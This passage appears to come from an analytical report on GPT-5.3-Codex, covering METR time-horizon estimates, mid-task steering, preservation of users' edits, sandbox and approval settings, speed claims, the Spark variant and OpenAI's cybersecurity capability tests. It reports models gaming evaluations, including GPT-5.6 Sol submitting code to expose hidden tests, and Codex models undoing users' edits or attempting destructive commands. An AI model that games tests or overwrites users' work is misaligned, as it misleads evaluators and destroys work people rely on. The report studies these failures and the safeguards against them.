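METR's 95% confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, which for GPT-5.3-Codex would mean roughly 3 to 12 hours. Its differences of eight minutes from GPT-5.4 and four minutes from GPT-5.2 are therefore too small to be meaningful. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is especially weak because METR ran that model at xhigh effort. Better scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex improved on GPT-5.2 in some kinds of work, but METR's result is not evidence that it could finish longer tasks.

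### Was Claude Opus 4.6 really twice as good?

After the correction, Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, but the two models' predicted success rates are much closer than that on most tasks. The table uses the first published figures for both models because they include a matching pair of horizons for each.

| Human time for the task | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
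| 15 minutes | 89% | 90% |
| 2 hours | 68% | 74% |
| 8 hours | 47% | 58% |

The models' success rates are level on short tasks and 6 percentage points apart on two-hour tasks. Because both curves are fairly flat, a small difference in success rates makes a large difference in the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

Most of Opus 4.6's lead may also depend on a few tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%. If GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon also changed by no more than 10%, Opus 4.6 would be ahead by 10% to 40% on the private tasks, which is well within the margin of error.

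The RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of this effect. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. In these tasks the agent has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program, which Opus 4.6 is generally strong at. Its lead on METR's measure is therefore better evidence of skill at optimisation than of a general advantage on long tasks.

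### Why the estimate is so uncertain

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Only 228 tasks cover lengths from a second to more than a day, so the few long ones have a large influence on the estimates for the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 with a revised task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Most of the new estimates were still within the old confidence intervals, but this reflects the width of the intervals as much as the stability of the method.

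*How to game the METR plot* criticised the earlier set because only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Many of those were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning problems, which AI companies deliberately train their models to solve. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find software vulnerabilities, so its horizon on other kinds of programming could be shorter.

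The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its professionals fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. A task listed at six hours could easily be a two-hour task that gave one person trouble. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, because an overestimate can itself put a task among the longest. METR estimates that correcting for this might shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

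The logistic curve can also give a model a longer time horizon because it failed some easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

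Nguyen and Fithian tested a more flexible curve on the same kind of data. They found that for AI models, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than the baseline, a version of METR's method that gives every model the same slope. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so it matters less for GPT-5.3-Codex.

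The harness seems to matter less here than on Terminal-Bench 2.0. METR normally runs models in its own harnesses, and some critics suspected that this put OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. METR (2026) therefore ran GPT-5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Neither harness outperformed METR's own. The comparison did not include GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is unclear whether that model would have done better in Codex.

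### What the horizon means for everyday work

METR's professionals start each task without knowing the project, as the agents do, so a programmer who maintains the software every day would often be faster. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. A task at GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon of nearly six hours might take an experienced member of the team much less time.

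The tasks are also neater than most paid work, because each has clear instructions, needs no discussion with colleagues and produces something a program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. For example, maintainers rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

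For a developer deciding what to give the model, the 80% horizon is probably more useful than the 50% one. It was 47 minutes in METR's first estimate and is likely to be somewhat longer after the correction. A developer who splits a day's work into pieces of about that size, and checks each piece before starting the next, can catch a failure early. OpenAI's game demonstration also ran over many turns, but its follow-up messages didn't depend on anyone checking the results.

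### Newer models and the limits of the method

In early 2026, METR described even its expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models already solved most of it. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR regards any horizon estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May 2026, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours.

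Cheating has made the newer results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In some attempts, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
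|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. METR's standard method gives GPT-5.6 Sol about twice the time horizon of GPT-5.3-Codex, but the low end of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is below GPT-5.3-Codex's estimate. How METR counts cheating could also affect the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex, which often exploited available answers in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

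Longer tasks are difficult to create because METR wants several successful attempts at each by skilled professionals, and every attempt at a one-week task takes a week. Work that long also tends to depend on other people or on knowledge that the instructions don't contain. METR and Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, the benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.6 recreated the bioinformatics toolkit, partly to provide longer tasks. Its tasks were less representative than METR's existing ones, and models could already solve some of them before the benchmark was finished.

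## Steering the model and protecting the user's work

Users can correct GPT-5.3-Codex during a task instead of waiting for it to finish hours of work in the wrong direction. But a person and an agent working on the same files can damage each other's work, and Codex models tended to undo edits that users made during a run. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to do this. Its score improved on OpenAI's main test of the problem, but it did worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on a harder test.

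### When a message reaches the model

A user who writes to Codex during a task can steer it or queue the message. Steering adds the message to the running turn, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which documents the interface behind products such as the code editor extension. In its example, the user asks Codex to run the tests and then adds, "Actually focus on failing tests first." A queued message waits until the turn ends and then starts a new one. A user can also interrupt, which cancels the turn.

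A steering message doesn't reach GPT-5.3-Codex immediately, because the model takes in new text only at the start of a call. The harness holds the message until the current call and the commands it requested have finished, then adds it to the end of the conversation for the next call. GitHub describes the same order for its Copilot harness. The wait may last a few seconds, or many minutes if the agent has just started a slow set of tests.

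OpenAI has since made steering faster. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, a developer can send GPT-6 models an update that cuts a response short, but GPT-5.6 and earlier models do not support steering. "Steering" here means the newer API feature, since Codex could already pass messages to older models between calls. The newer feature doesn't undo earlier actions or stop tools that are already running.

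OpenAI advertised that users could steer GPT-5.3-Codex "without losing context". The original request, the files the model has read and the results of its commands stay in the conversation history unless compaction removes them. A queued message keeps the same history, so the advantage of steering is that the correction arrives sooner. Users can change the model, the working folder or the sandbox settings only when a new turn starts, not through a steering message.

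### A correction in the middle of a task

Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a feature that lets an online shop's customers download their invoices. Codex reads the code for orders, reports that it will give each invoice a new number, and writes the download page. It then starts the shop's tests, which take two minutes.

Twenty seconds later the developer reads the report and types, "Use the existing order numbers." The tests keep running. When they finish, the harness adds their results and the developer's message to the conversation and calls the model again. The model keeps the download page, replaces the function that created new numbers, and runs the tests again. Its closing note says that invoices now use the order numbers.

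If the developer had queued the message, the agent would have finished the version with new numbers before changing it in the next turn. By then it might also have written tests and help pages that mentioned the new numbers, and those would need changing too.

### Settings and progress updates

In the command-line version of Codex, pressing Enter during a task sends a message immediately, and pressing Tab queues it. *Make steer stable by default (#10690)*, a description of the code change, explains that Enter used to queue messages unless the user had turned on an experimental steering mode. OpenAI made steering the default in version 0.98.0, which GitClear's *Codex* (2026) dates to February 5, the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

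Steering is therefore a harness feature that predates this model. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.3-Codex itself responds well to corrections. *Mid-Turn Steering in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for programmers, reports that earlier models received steering messages but handled them inconsistently, sometimes awkwardly combining the old plan with the new one. Vaughan found that GPT-5.3-Codex kept its finished work and fitted the new instruction in more naturally. OpenAI published no benchmark score for this, so the evidence is mostly users' impressions.

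The Codex app offers the same choice under Settings > General > Follow-up behavior. OpenAI told users at launch to enable steering there, which suggests it was off by default. If so, the same message could steer the agent in the command-line program but wait for the next turn in the app.

The app's first version of steering sent an ordinary request to start a turn while another turn was running, according to *feat(app-server): turn/steer API (#10821)*. If the running turn ended just before the message arrived, Codex started a new turn by mistake. OpenAI then added a separate steering request, which fails if no turn is running.

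Steering is useful only if the user can tell when the agent is going wrong. OpenAI says that with GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex gives frequent updates on progress and key decisions, and that users can ask questions or discuss approaches while it works. Codex can also show a plan, with each step marked as pending, in progress or completed, and a running record of the turn's file changes. The record is the better check, because the model writes the updates and may leave things out.

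### Users' experience of steering

Users' early reports were mostly favourable. thezvi collected several in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Siqi Chen called the ability to redirect the command-line agent instantly "so underrated", and Vox valued being able to catch a wrong direction before the task finished. Nick Dobos sometimes queued five to ten messages in the app, then chose one to send immediately. thezvi believed that sending a message in the rival Claude Code effectively interrupted the task, which gave Codex an advantage on long jobs.

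Other users had trouble with steering. One user in *A practical Codex app Steer workflow* expected a steering message to change the current response, but Codex applied it only after the turn had finished. Steering therefore worked like queueing, though the user found this handy for lining up the stages of a task. Another user, quoted by thezvi, found the model's process hard to follow because the model used tools in odd ways, which would also make it harder to know when to step in.

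These posts come from people who chose to write about the model, often within days of its release. They show that steering worked for some users, but not how often a correction succeeded or how much time it saved.

### The alpha-test finding

OpenAI's own evidence about working with the model comes from its alpha test. A researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn. The model wrote several simple classifiers using regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, to estimate how often the agent asked for clarification, how often users responded positively or negatively, and how much progress the agent made. It then ran the classifiers over all the session logs and wrote a report. OpenAI concluded that users were happier, and that the agent made more progress per turn and asked fewer clarifying questions.

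This is weak evidence, because text patterns can easily misclassify messages. A pattern that counts "perfect" as praise would also count "Perfect, now the login is broken." A pattern that matches words like "fixed" or "done" might measure how often the agent claims success. OpenAI published no figures or error rates for the classifiers, and didn't say whether anyone had checked their results by hand or whether the testers had given the old and new models similar tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote both the classifiers and the report on its own performance.

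Steering itself could also raise progress per turn. A task with two queued corrections takes three turns, but the same task with two steering messages takes one, so its measured progress per turn would triple. OpenAI doesn't say whether the analysis allowed for this.

Fewer clarifying questions can mean that the model understood its users better, as OpenAI concluded, or that it guessed more often. The difference matters most when a wrong guess could destroy the user's work.

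### Undoing the user's edits

While the agent works on the invoices, the developer might change the payment period in the same files from 30 days to 14. The agent later compares the files with the last saved version and finds a change it didn't make. If it takes the change for a mistake, it may restore the old version and delete the developer's edit.

OpenAI found that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits during a run. In training, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving those edits in place. OpenAI also added instructions to the command-line program for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

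To check the result, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 88%, up from 76% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which halved the failure rate from 24% to 12%. *Enterprise AI Analysis* reproduces OpenAI's results, which include 66% for GPT-5-Codex, 70% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 75% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The latest gain of 12 points is larger than the 10 points gained from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases. If the two latest scores are independent, the test would need at least about 77 cases for the gain to exceed the 95% margin of error.

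OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, includes a harder test. After a long run, the agent has to undo its own changes and leave the simulated user's work alone. The table combines the results with those OpenAI added for GPT-5.5.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided destructive actions | 76% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
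| Long runs: preserved the user's work | 18% | 8% | 53% | 57% |
| Long runs: undid its own changes perfectly | 9% | 1% | 18% | 52% |

GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on both parts of the harder test. Its training rewarded it for leaving a user's edits alone, which it can do without remembering exactly what it changed itself. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 on that skill, and the scores rose sharply. Asking GPT-5.3-Codex to "undo everything you did" is therefore risky if the user has edited files during a long session.

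GPT-5.3-Codex's 88% score reflects its instructions as well as its training. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5.6 system card that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, so a developer who runs the model in another harness without them may get less protection. A model can also avoid damage without finishing the job. In the same system card, GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting the user's work in 88% of cases, but it both avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly in only 44%. OpenAI has not published the combined score for GPT-5.3-Codex.

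thezvi welcomed the improvement but noted that a 12% failure rate still left users at risk. Most of the serious damage comes from a few commands, thezvi argued, so Codex could make the model stop and reconsider before it runs one of them.

### What the sandbox allows

The sandbox limits the damage when the model makes a mistake. On a user's computer, it blocks network access by default and lets the agent change files only in the project folder and temporary folders. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. In the cloud, the agent runs in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers, also without network access unless the user allows it.

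Blocking network access makes it harder for the agent to leak data and reduces its exposure to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or another source it reads. Codex can still search the web, but by default it gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation warns users to treat those results as untrusted too.

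The default limits let the agent read files elsewhere on the computer and only partly protect the project itself. OpenAI's system card lists four dangerous commands, including `git push --force`, which can overwrite a shared copy of a project, and `rm -rf`, which deletes files and folders. The sandbox should block `git push --force` because it normally needs the network, but `rm -rf` can delete the developer's work inside the project folder without leaving the sandbox.

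The sandbox makes the `.git` folder, which holds the project's saved history, read-only. OpenAI recommends saving work to Git, the most common system for tracking versions of code, before giving Codex a task and often during it. Edits saved to Git are much easier to recover than edits that exist only in the open files.

### Approvals and autonomy

In its default mode for projects that use Git, Codex reads files, edits them and runs commands in the project folder without asking. It asks for approval before it edits files elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network. For example, if the invoice page needs a package that isn't on the computer, Codex has to ask before downloading it. The user can allow the command once, allow it for the rest of the session or refuse. For folders without version control, Codex recommends a read-only mode, in which it needs approval for any edit.

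| Setting | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and answer questions |
| Ask before untrusted commands | Edit project files and run commands known to be safe |
| Default for Git projects | Edit project files and run commands inside the sandbox |
| Full access | Do anything the user's account can do |

The second setting provides some of the protection that thezvi wanted, because Codex asks before it runs destructive Git commands. But each request stops the agent until someone answers, so a developer who leaves it working overnight may find that it stopped in the first hour. Users can turn off approval requests and keep the sandbox, and the agent then does what it can within the sandbox's limits. OpenAI advises against full access, which removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

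The model also has to judge when to ask for confirmation. On OpenAI's test of whether a model does this while operating a computer, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 99% for both financial transactions and high-stakes messages, but 91% for general confirmations. GPT-5.2 scored 100%, 100% and 94%. One user quoted by thezvi liked that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't always ask for permission and was better than GPT-5.2-Codex at getting around obstacles.

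In later models, greater independence can make overwriting the user's work more likely. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on the extra cautious instructions so that the model could work more independently. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided overwriting the user's work in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI still advises users to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks.

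## Speed and token use

At launch, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.3-Codex ran 25% faster and needed fewer tokens than any earlier model. One launch-day post put its token use at less than half of GPT-5.2-Codex's. Together, these gains would cut token-generation time by about 60%. Outside testers have measured the model's speed and cost, but not in a way that confirms either comparison. The smaller GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark is much faster but less accurate.

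### Where the time goes

OpenAI estimates how long a coding task takes by adding four parts:

task time = output tokens / tokens per second + prefill time + tool time + network time

Output tokens include the model's reasoning as well as its commands and messages. Prefill is the processing of the prompt before the model produces its first output token, and caching shortens it. Tool time is how long commands, such as a project's tests, take to run.

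Suppose a task takes GPT-5.2-Codex 60 minutes, with 40 minutes of generating tokens and 20 minutes of running tests. Leaving out prefill and network time, OpenAI's claims would change the total like this:

| Change | Generating tokens | Running tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 min | 20 min | 60 min |
| 25% more tokens per second | 32 min | 20 min | 52 min |
| Half as many tokens | 20 min | 20 min | 40 min |
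| Both | 16 min | 20 min | 36 min |

The two gains multiply, so generation becomes 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as fast. The whole task becomes only 1.7 times as fast, because neither claim covers the time spent running tools. A two-minute test suite still takes two minutes, though a model that solves the problem in fewer steps may run it less often.

### The 25% claim

OpenAI credits the 25% speed increase to improvements in its infrastructure and its inference software, which runs the trained model on OpenAI's servers. With this increase, generation that took 60 minutes would take 48 minutes, or 20% less time.

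OpenAI didn't name a baseline when it explained the figure. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex* names GPT-5.2-Codex, which is probably correct because OpenAI compares the new model with GPT-5.2-Codex throughout the announcement. A copy of Wikipedia's article on the model mistakenly names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since OpenAI doesn't mention that model in the announcement.

The speed gain may come mostly from better serving software, not the model itself. Such software can speed up other models too, so GPT-5.2-Codex might also have become faster on the same system. OpenAI claimed the gain only for Codex users, and it may not apply to developers who call the model through the API.

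### Fewer tokens for the same score

OpenAI supported its claim about token use with a chart of SWE-Bench Pro scores against output tokens. thezvi concluded that token efficiency had improved but that the best performance had not, which fits GPT-5.3-Codex's near-tie with GPT-5.2-Codex on the benchmark. Its advantage there was therefore mainly that it needed fewer tokens to reach a solution.

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex used "fewer tokens than any prior model", without specifying whose models it meant. Neowin reported a narrower claim, that the model used fewer tokens than earlier Codex models.

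The stronger claim is "Less than half the tokens of 5.2-Codex for same tasks" and a gain of more than 25% in speed per token. It comes from a launch-day post that thezvi reproduces alongside others by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The formal announcement includes no such figure for token use. The post is also imprecise about other numbers, giving 76% for Terminal-Bench 2.0 where the announcement gives 77.3%.

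The post doesn't define "same tasks." OpenAI might have compared the models at the same reasoning effort, or at whatever effort each needed to reach the same score. It might also have counted only tasks that both models solved, which would leave out long failed attempts. A developer who switches from GPT-5.2-Codex therefore might not use half as many tokens.

### Outside measurements of speed

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh)* compares GPT-5.3-Codex with an Anthropic model released four months later.

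| Measurement | GPT-5.3-Codex, xhigh | Claude Sonnet 5, high |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed | 121 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s |
| Wait before the answer starts | 58.2 s | 10.0 s |
| Total time for a 500-token answer | 62.3 s | 18.4 s |

GPT-5.3-Codex generates tokens twice as fast but takes more than three times as long to deliver a short answer. It probably spends most of that time reasoning. At 121 tokens per second, 58 seconds is enough for about 7,000 reasoning tokens, 14 times the length of the answer. Lower reasoning effort should shorten the wait, and the gap matters less when the model is writing a lot of code.

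CloudPrice's page on the model lists a similar wait, 57 seconds, but an output speed of only 88 tokens per second. The higher speed is 37% above the lower one, a bigger difference than the 25% improvement OpenAI claimed. Speed can vary with server load, so a fair test of that claim would have timed GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex side by side in Codex.

Users judge speed by how long the whole job takes. One early user quoted by thezvi found GPT-5.3-Codex significantly more autonomous than Claude Opus 4.5, "though slower".

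### Outside measurements of cost

Faster generation doesn't lower the bill, because OpenAI charges by the token. Using fewer tokens does, and output tokens matter most. Artificial Analysis calculates an average price of about $1.87 per million tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex, which matches a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output at list prices:

0.7 × $0.175 + 0.2 × $1.75 + 0.1 × $14 = $1.87

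Output makes up a tenth of the tokens in this mix but three quarters of the cost. Halving output alone would cut the cost by 37%, compared with 50% for halving tokens of every kind.

GPT-5.3-Codex was cheap for its results, costing much less to run than Claude Opus 4.6 in both *SWE-Chain* and the tests by Orlanski and colleagues. These costs depend on the companies' prices and harnesses as well as the number of tokens, so they don't test the claim about GPT-5.2-Codex.

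### GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark

OpenAI designed GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark for quick edits while a developer watches. It is a smaller version of the full model, and OpenAI released it as a preview on February 12, 2026. Spark accepts only text and has a context window of 128,000 tokens, about a third of the full model's. OpenAI said it generated more than 1,000 tokens per second. Nine days later, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that Spark was now about 30% faster and generated over 1,200 tokens per second.

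InfoQ's *OpenAI Codex-Spark Achieves Ultra-Fast Coding Speeds on Cerebras Hardware* (2026) puts the speedup at about 15 times. Vaughan (2026), in *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, gives the baseline as GPT-5.3-Codex at xhigh effort. Given Spark's original 1,000 tokens per second, a 15-fold gain implies that the full model ran at about 67. Spark's original speed is 8 to 11 times the later readings of 88 and 121 tokens per second.

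Spark's speed advantage is smaller on whole tasks than in token generation. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark Now Running at 1K Tokens Per Second* reports that when OpenAI asked both models to build a snake game, Spark took 9 seconds and GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort took nearly 43, which makes Spark a little under five times as fast. If both models produced the same number of tokens and Spark generated them 15 times as fast, these times are consistent with the full model spending about 36 seconds generating tokens and each model spending about 7 seconds on other work.

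OpenAI also changed Codex to keep one connection to the servers open instead of starting a new one for each call. Together with related changes, this cut the overhead of each exchange between Codex and the servers by 80% and the time to the first token by half. For example, if the overhead had been half a second per exchange, a task with 200 calls would have spent 100 seconds on it before the changes and 20 seconds after. OpenAI turned the new connection on for Spark first and said it would soon be the default for all models. OpenAI wouldn't give the actual delays when asked, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI deploys Cerebras chips for 15x faster code generation*.

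### Why the Cerebras hardware is fast

OpenAI runs the full GPT-5.3-Codex on NVIDIA GPUs and Spark on Cerebras's Wafer Scale Engine 3, a chip about the size of a dinner plate. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras uses most of the wafer as one.

To produce each token, a processor has to read the model weights that token needs. In a GPU, most of the weights are in memory outside the processor chip, and moving them takes time. Suppose each token needs 20 gigabytes of weights and the memory can deliver 8 terabytes per second. One GPU then can't generate more than 400 tokens per second for a single user, however fast it calculates. Splitting the model across several GPUs helps up to a point, but the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer, and those exchanges take longer as more GPUs are added.

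Each Cerebras wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory next to 900,000 small processing cores (Cerebras, 2026). This memory can deliver 21 petabytes per second, more than 2,600 times the rate in the example, so reading the weights is no longer the main limit. Models too large for one wafer have to be spread over several. Each wafer keeps its own layers in memory and passes only intermediate results to the next.

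Spark's smaller size presumably also helps, because fewer weights move for each token. OpenAI hasn't published Spark's speed on GPUs, so the effects of model size and hardware are hard to separate. OpenAI told VentureBeat that GPUs still produce the cheapest tokens for broad use, which helps explain why it didn't move everything to Cerebras.

### What Spark gives up

VentureBeat reported that Spark scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on both SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0. In its February announcement, Cerebras (2026) compared Spark with a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, and said Spark did better on the same benchmarks. ServeTheHome dropped the "mini" and reported that Spark was better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which is a much stronger claim. In outside tests on harder work, Orlanski and colleagues found that Spark passed about a quarter as many stages as the full model.

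Spark is fast partly because, by default, it makes small edits and runs tests only when the user asks. This saves tool time but leaves more mistakes for the user to find. thezvi warned that fixing poor code usually takes longer than getting it right the first time.

Willison asked GPT-5.3-Codex and Spark to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. GPT-5.3-Codex at medium effort was significantly slower, but its pelican was "a lot better". Willison still valued Spark's speed because it let a developer try one idea after another without losing concentration. Spark is therefore better suited to changes that a person can check at a glance, such as page layout, than to bugs whose effects may appear elsewhere.

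### After the preview

OpenAI gave ChatGPT Pro subscribers access to Spark, along with a few companies through the API. It set separate usage limits and warned of queues at busy times. SummarizeMeeting's *Codex Spark* reports that active Codex users on the cheaper Plus plan also had access until March 20. Spark never became a standard API model. *GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, in the third-party directory LLM Reference, now marks it as deprecated and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI doesn't include Spark in its list of upcoming API shutdowns, so the date and terms of its retirement are unclear.

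OpenAI has since offered faster service without switching users to a smaller model. In Codex, Fast mode ran GPT-5.4 at 1.5 times its normal speed for twice the credits, according to OpenAI's *Speed*. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a limited API preview of the full GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, which OpenAI says is up to 14 times the standard speed.

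Cerebras tested the faster service on a sample of GDPval tasks with results of similar quality, and the tasks finished 5.6 times as fast. If generation was 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time was spent on work that the new hardware didn't speed up.

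## Security tests: finding and exploiting software flaws

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because the model passed all three tests that OpenAI uses as warning signs. Those tests don't establish that the model could carry out a serious attack by itself, and an outside security company found the model about as capable as its predecessors. Because of the label, OpenAI sometimes switched ordinary users to an older model, and some complained that their work had nothing to do with security.

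### Why OpenAI chose the High level

OpenAI defines a model as having High capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. The model could do so by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required the same three skills. It uses one test for each skill.

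| Skill | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional capture-the-flag | Solved at least once in 12 attempts |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench | Success rate of single attempts |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber Range | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |

OpenAI considers excellent results on all three tests necessary for High capability, because each test measures a skill that serious attacks require. It does not consider them sufficient, because a model that passes all three might still fail on a real network, where people are watching for intruders. GPT-5.3-Codex's results therefore left open whether the model had reached High capability, and OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway.

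Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, quotes a post in which Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The system card is more cautious, saying only that OpenAI can't rule this out. It also doesn't give the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell whether the model passed easily or narrowly.

The framework's wording could suggest that OpenAI also needed safeguards for its internal use of any model at this level. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that can also work independently over long periods. It admitted it had no robust test of that ability and relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench.

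### Capture-the-flag: two different results

In a capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to find hidden text, called the flag, by exploiting a flaw in a program, a website or an encryption scheme. OpenAI's professional set uses public challenges that require at least two linked steps. The agent works on a Linux computer with common security tools installed.

OpenAI's system card reports no material change in peak performance from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex on the professional set of such challenges. But OpenAI's launch announcement reports a clear gain on "Cybersecurity Capture The Flag Challenges", where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6%, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 67.7% for GPT-5.2.

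Both can be true, because OpenAI's announcement didn't say which challenges it used or how many attempts each model got. OpenAI may have included easier challenges or measured success on single attempts, which can improve a lot while pass@12 barely changes. If a model's chance of solving a challenge rises from 40% to 60% per attempt, its chance of at least one success in 12 attempts rises from 99.8% to almost 100%. That would mean GPT-5.3-Codex had become more consistent without solving harder challenges, but OpenAI's published figures can't confirm this.

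### CVE-Bench: a gain of about three attempts

CVE-Bench tests whether an agent can find and exploit known flaws in real web applications, such as online shops and content-management systems. OpenAI told the agent what to achieve but not where the flaw was, and gave it no access to the application's source code. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because it had technical problems adapting the benchmark to its own systems.

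GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, those scores correspond to about 92 and 89 successes, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The small gap matters because OpenAI cited consistency as its reason for not rating GPT-5.2-Codex as High. In its December report on that model, OpenAI described the CVE-Bench result as strong but below the threshold, since even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with large-scale operations. Two months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High with a score about three points higher. GPT-5.2-Codex also did worse on Cyber Range, so CVE-Bench may not have been the only reason for the different ratings. But the change of category doesn't imply a large change in consistency.

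The benchmark is also a narrow measure of risk. OpenAI's security experts consider the software flaws it includes relatively straightforward, and OpenAI notes that flaws in web applications generally matter less than flaws in operating systems.

### Cyber Range: 12 of 15 scenarios

Cyber Range is OpenAI's set of simulated computer networks. The agent gets a broad objective and must plan its own way through several machines to achieve it. OpenAI added four scenarios for GPT-5.3-Codex, raising the total to 15.

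| Model | 11 older scenarios | 4 new scenarios | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 passed | 2 passed | 80% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 passed | 0 passed | 60% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 passed | 0 passed | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 passed | No results | 47% |

GPT-5.2's total is misleading because it counts the four scenarios without results as failures. On the 11 older ones, it passed 64%.

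GPT-5.3-Codex failed a scenario called Leaked Token, which GPT-5.2-Codex had solved by an unintended route. OpenAI then closed that route, so GPT-5.3-Codex faced a harder version. The system card's text says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the model that had solved the scenario, but its table lists GPT-5.2-Codex instead. The table is right, since the published totals add up only with its version and OpenAI's December report calls GPT-5.2-Codex the first model to solve the scenario.

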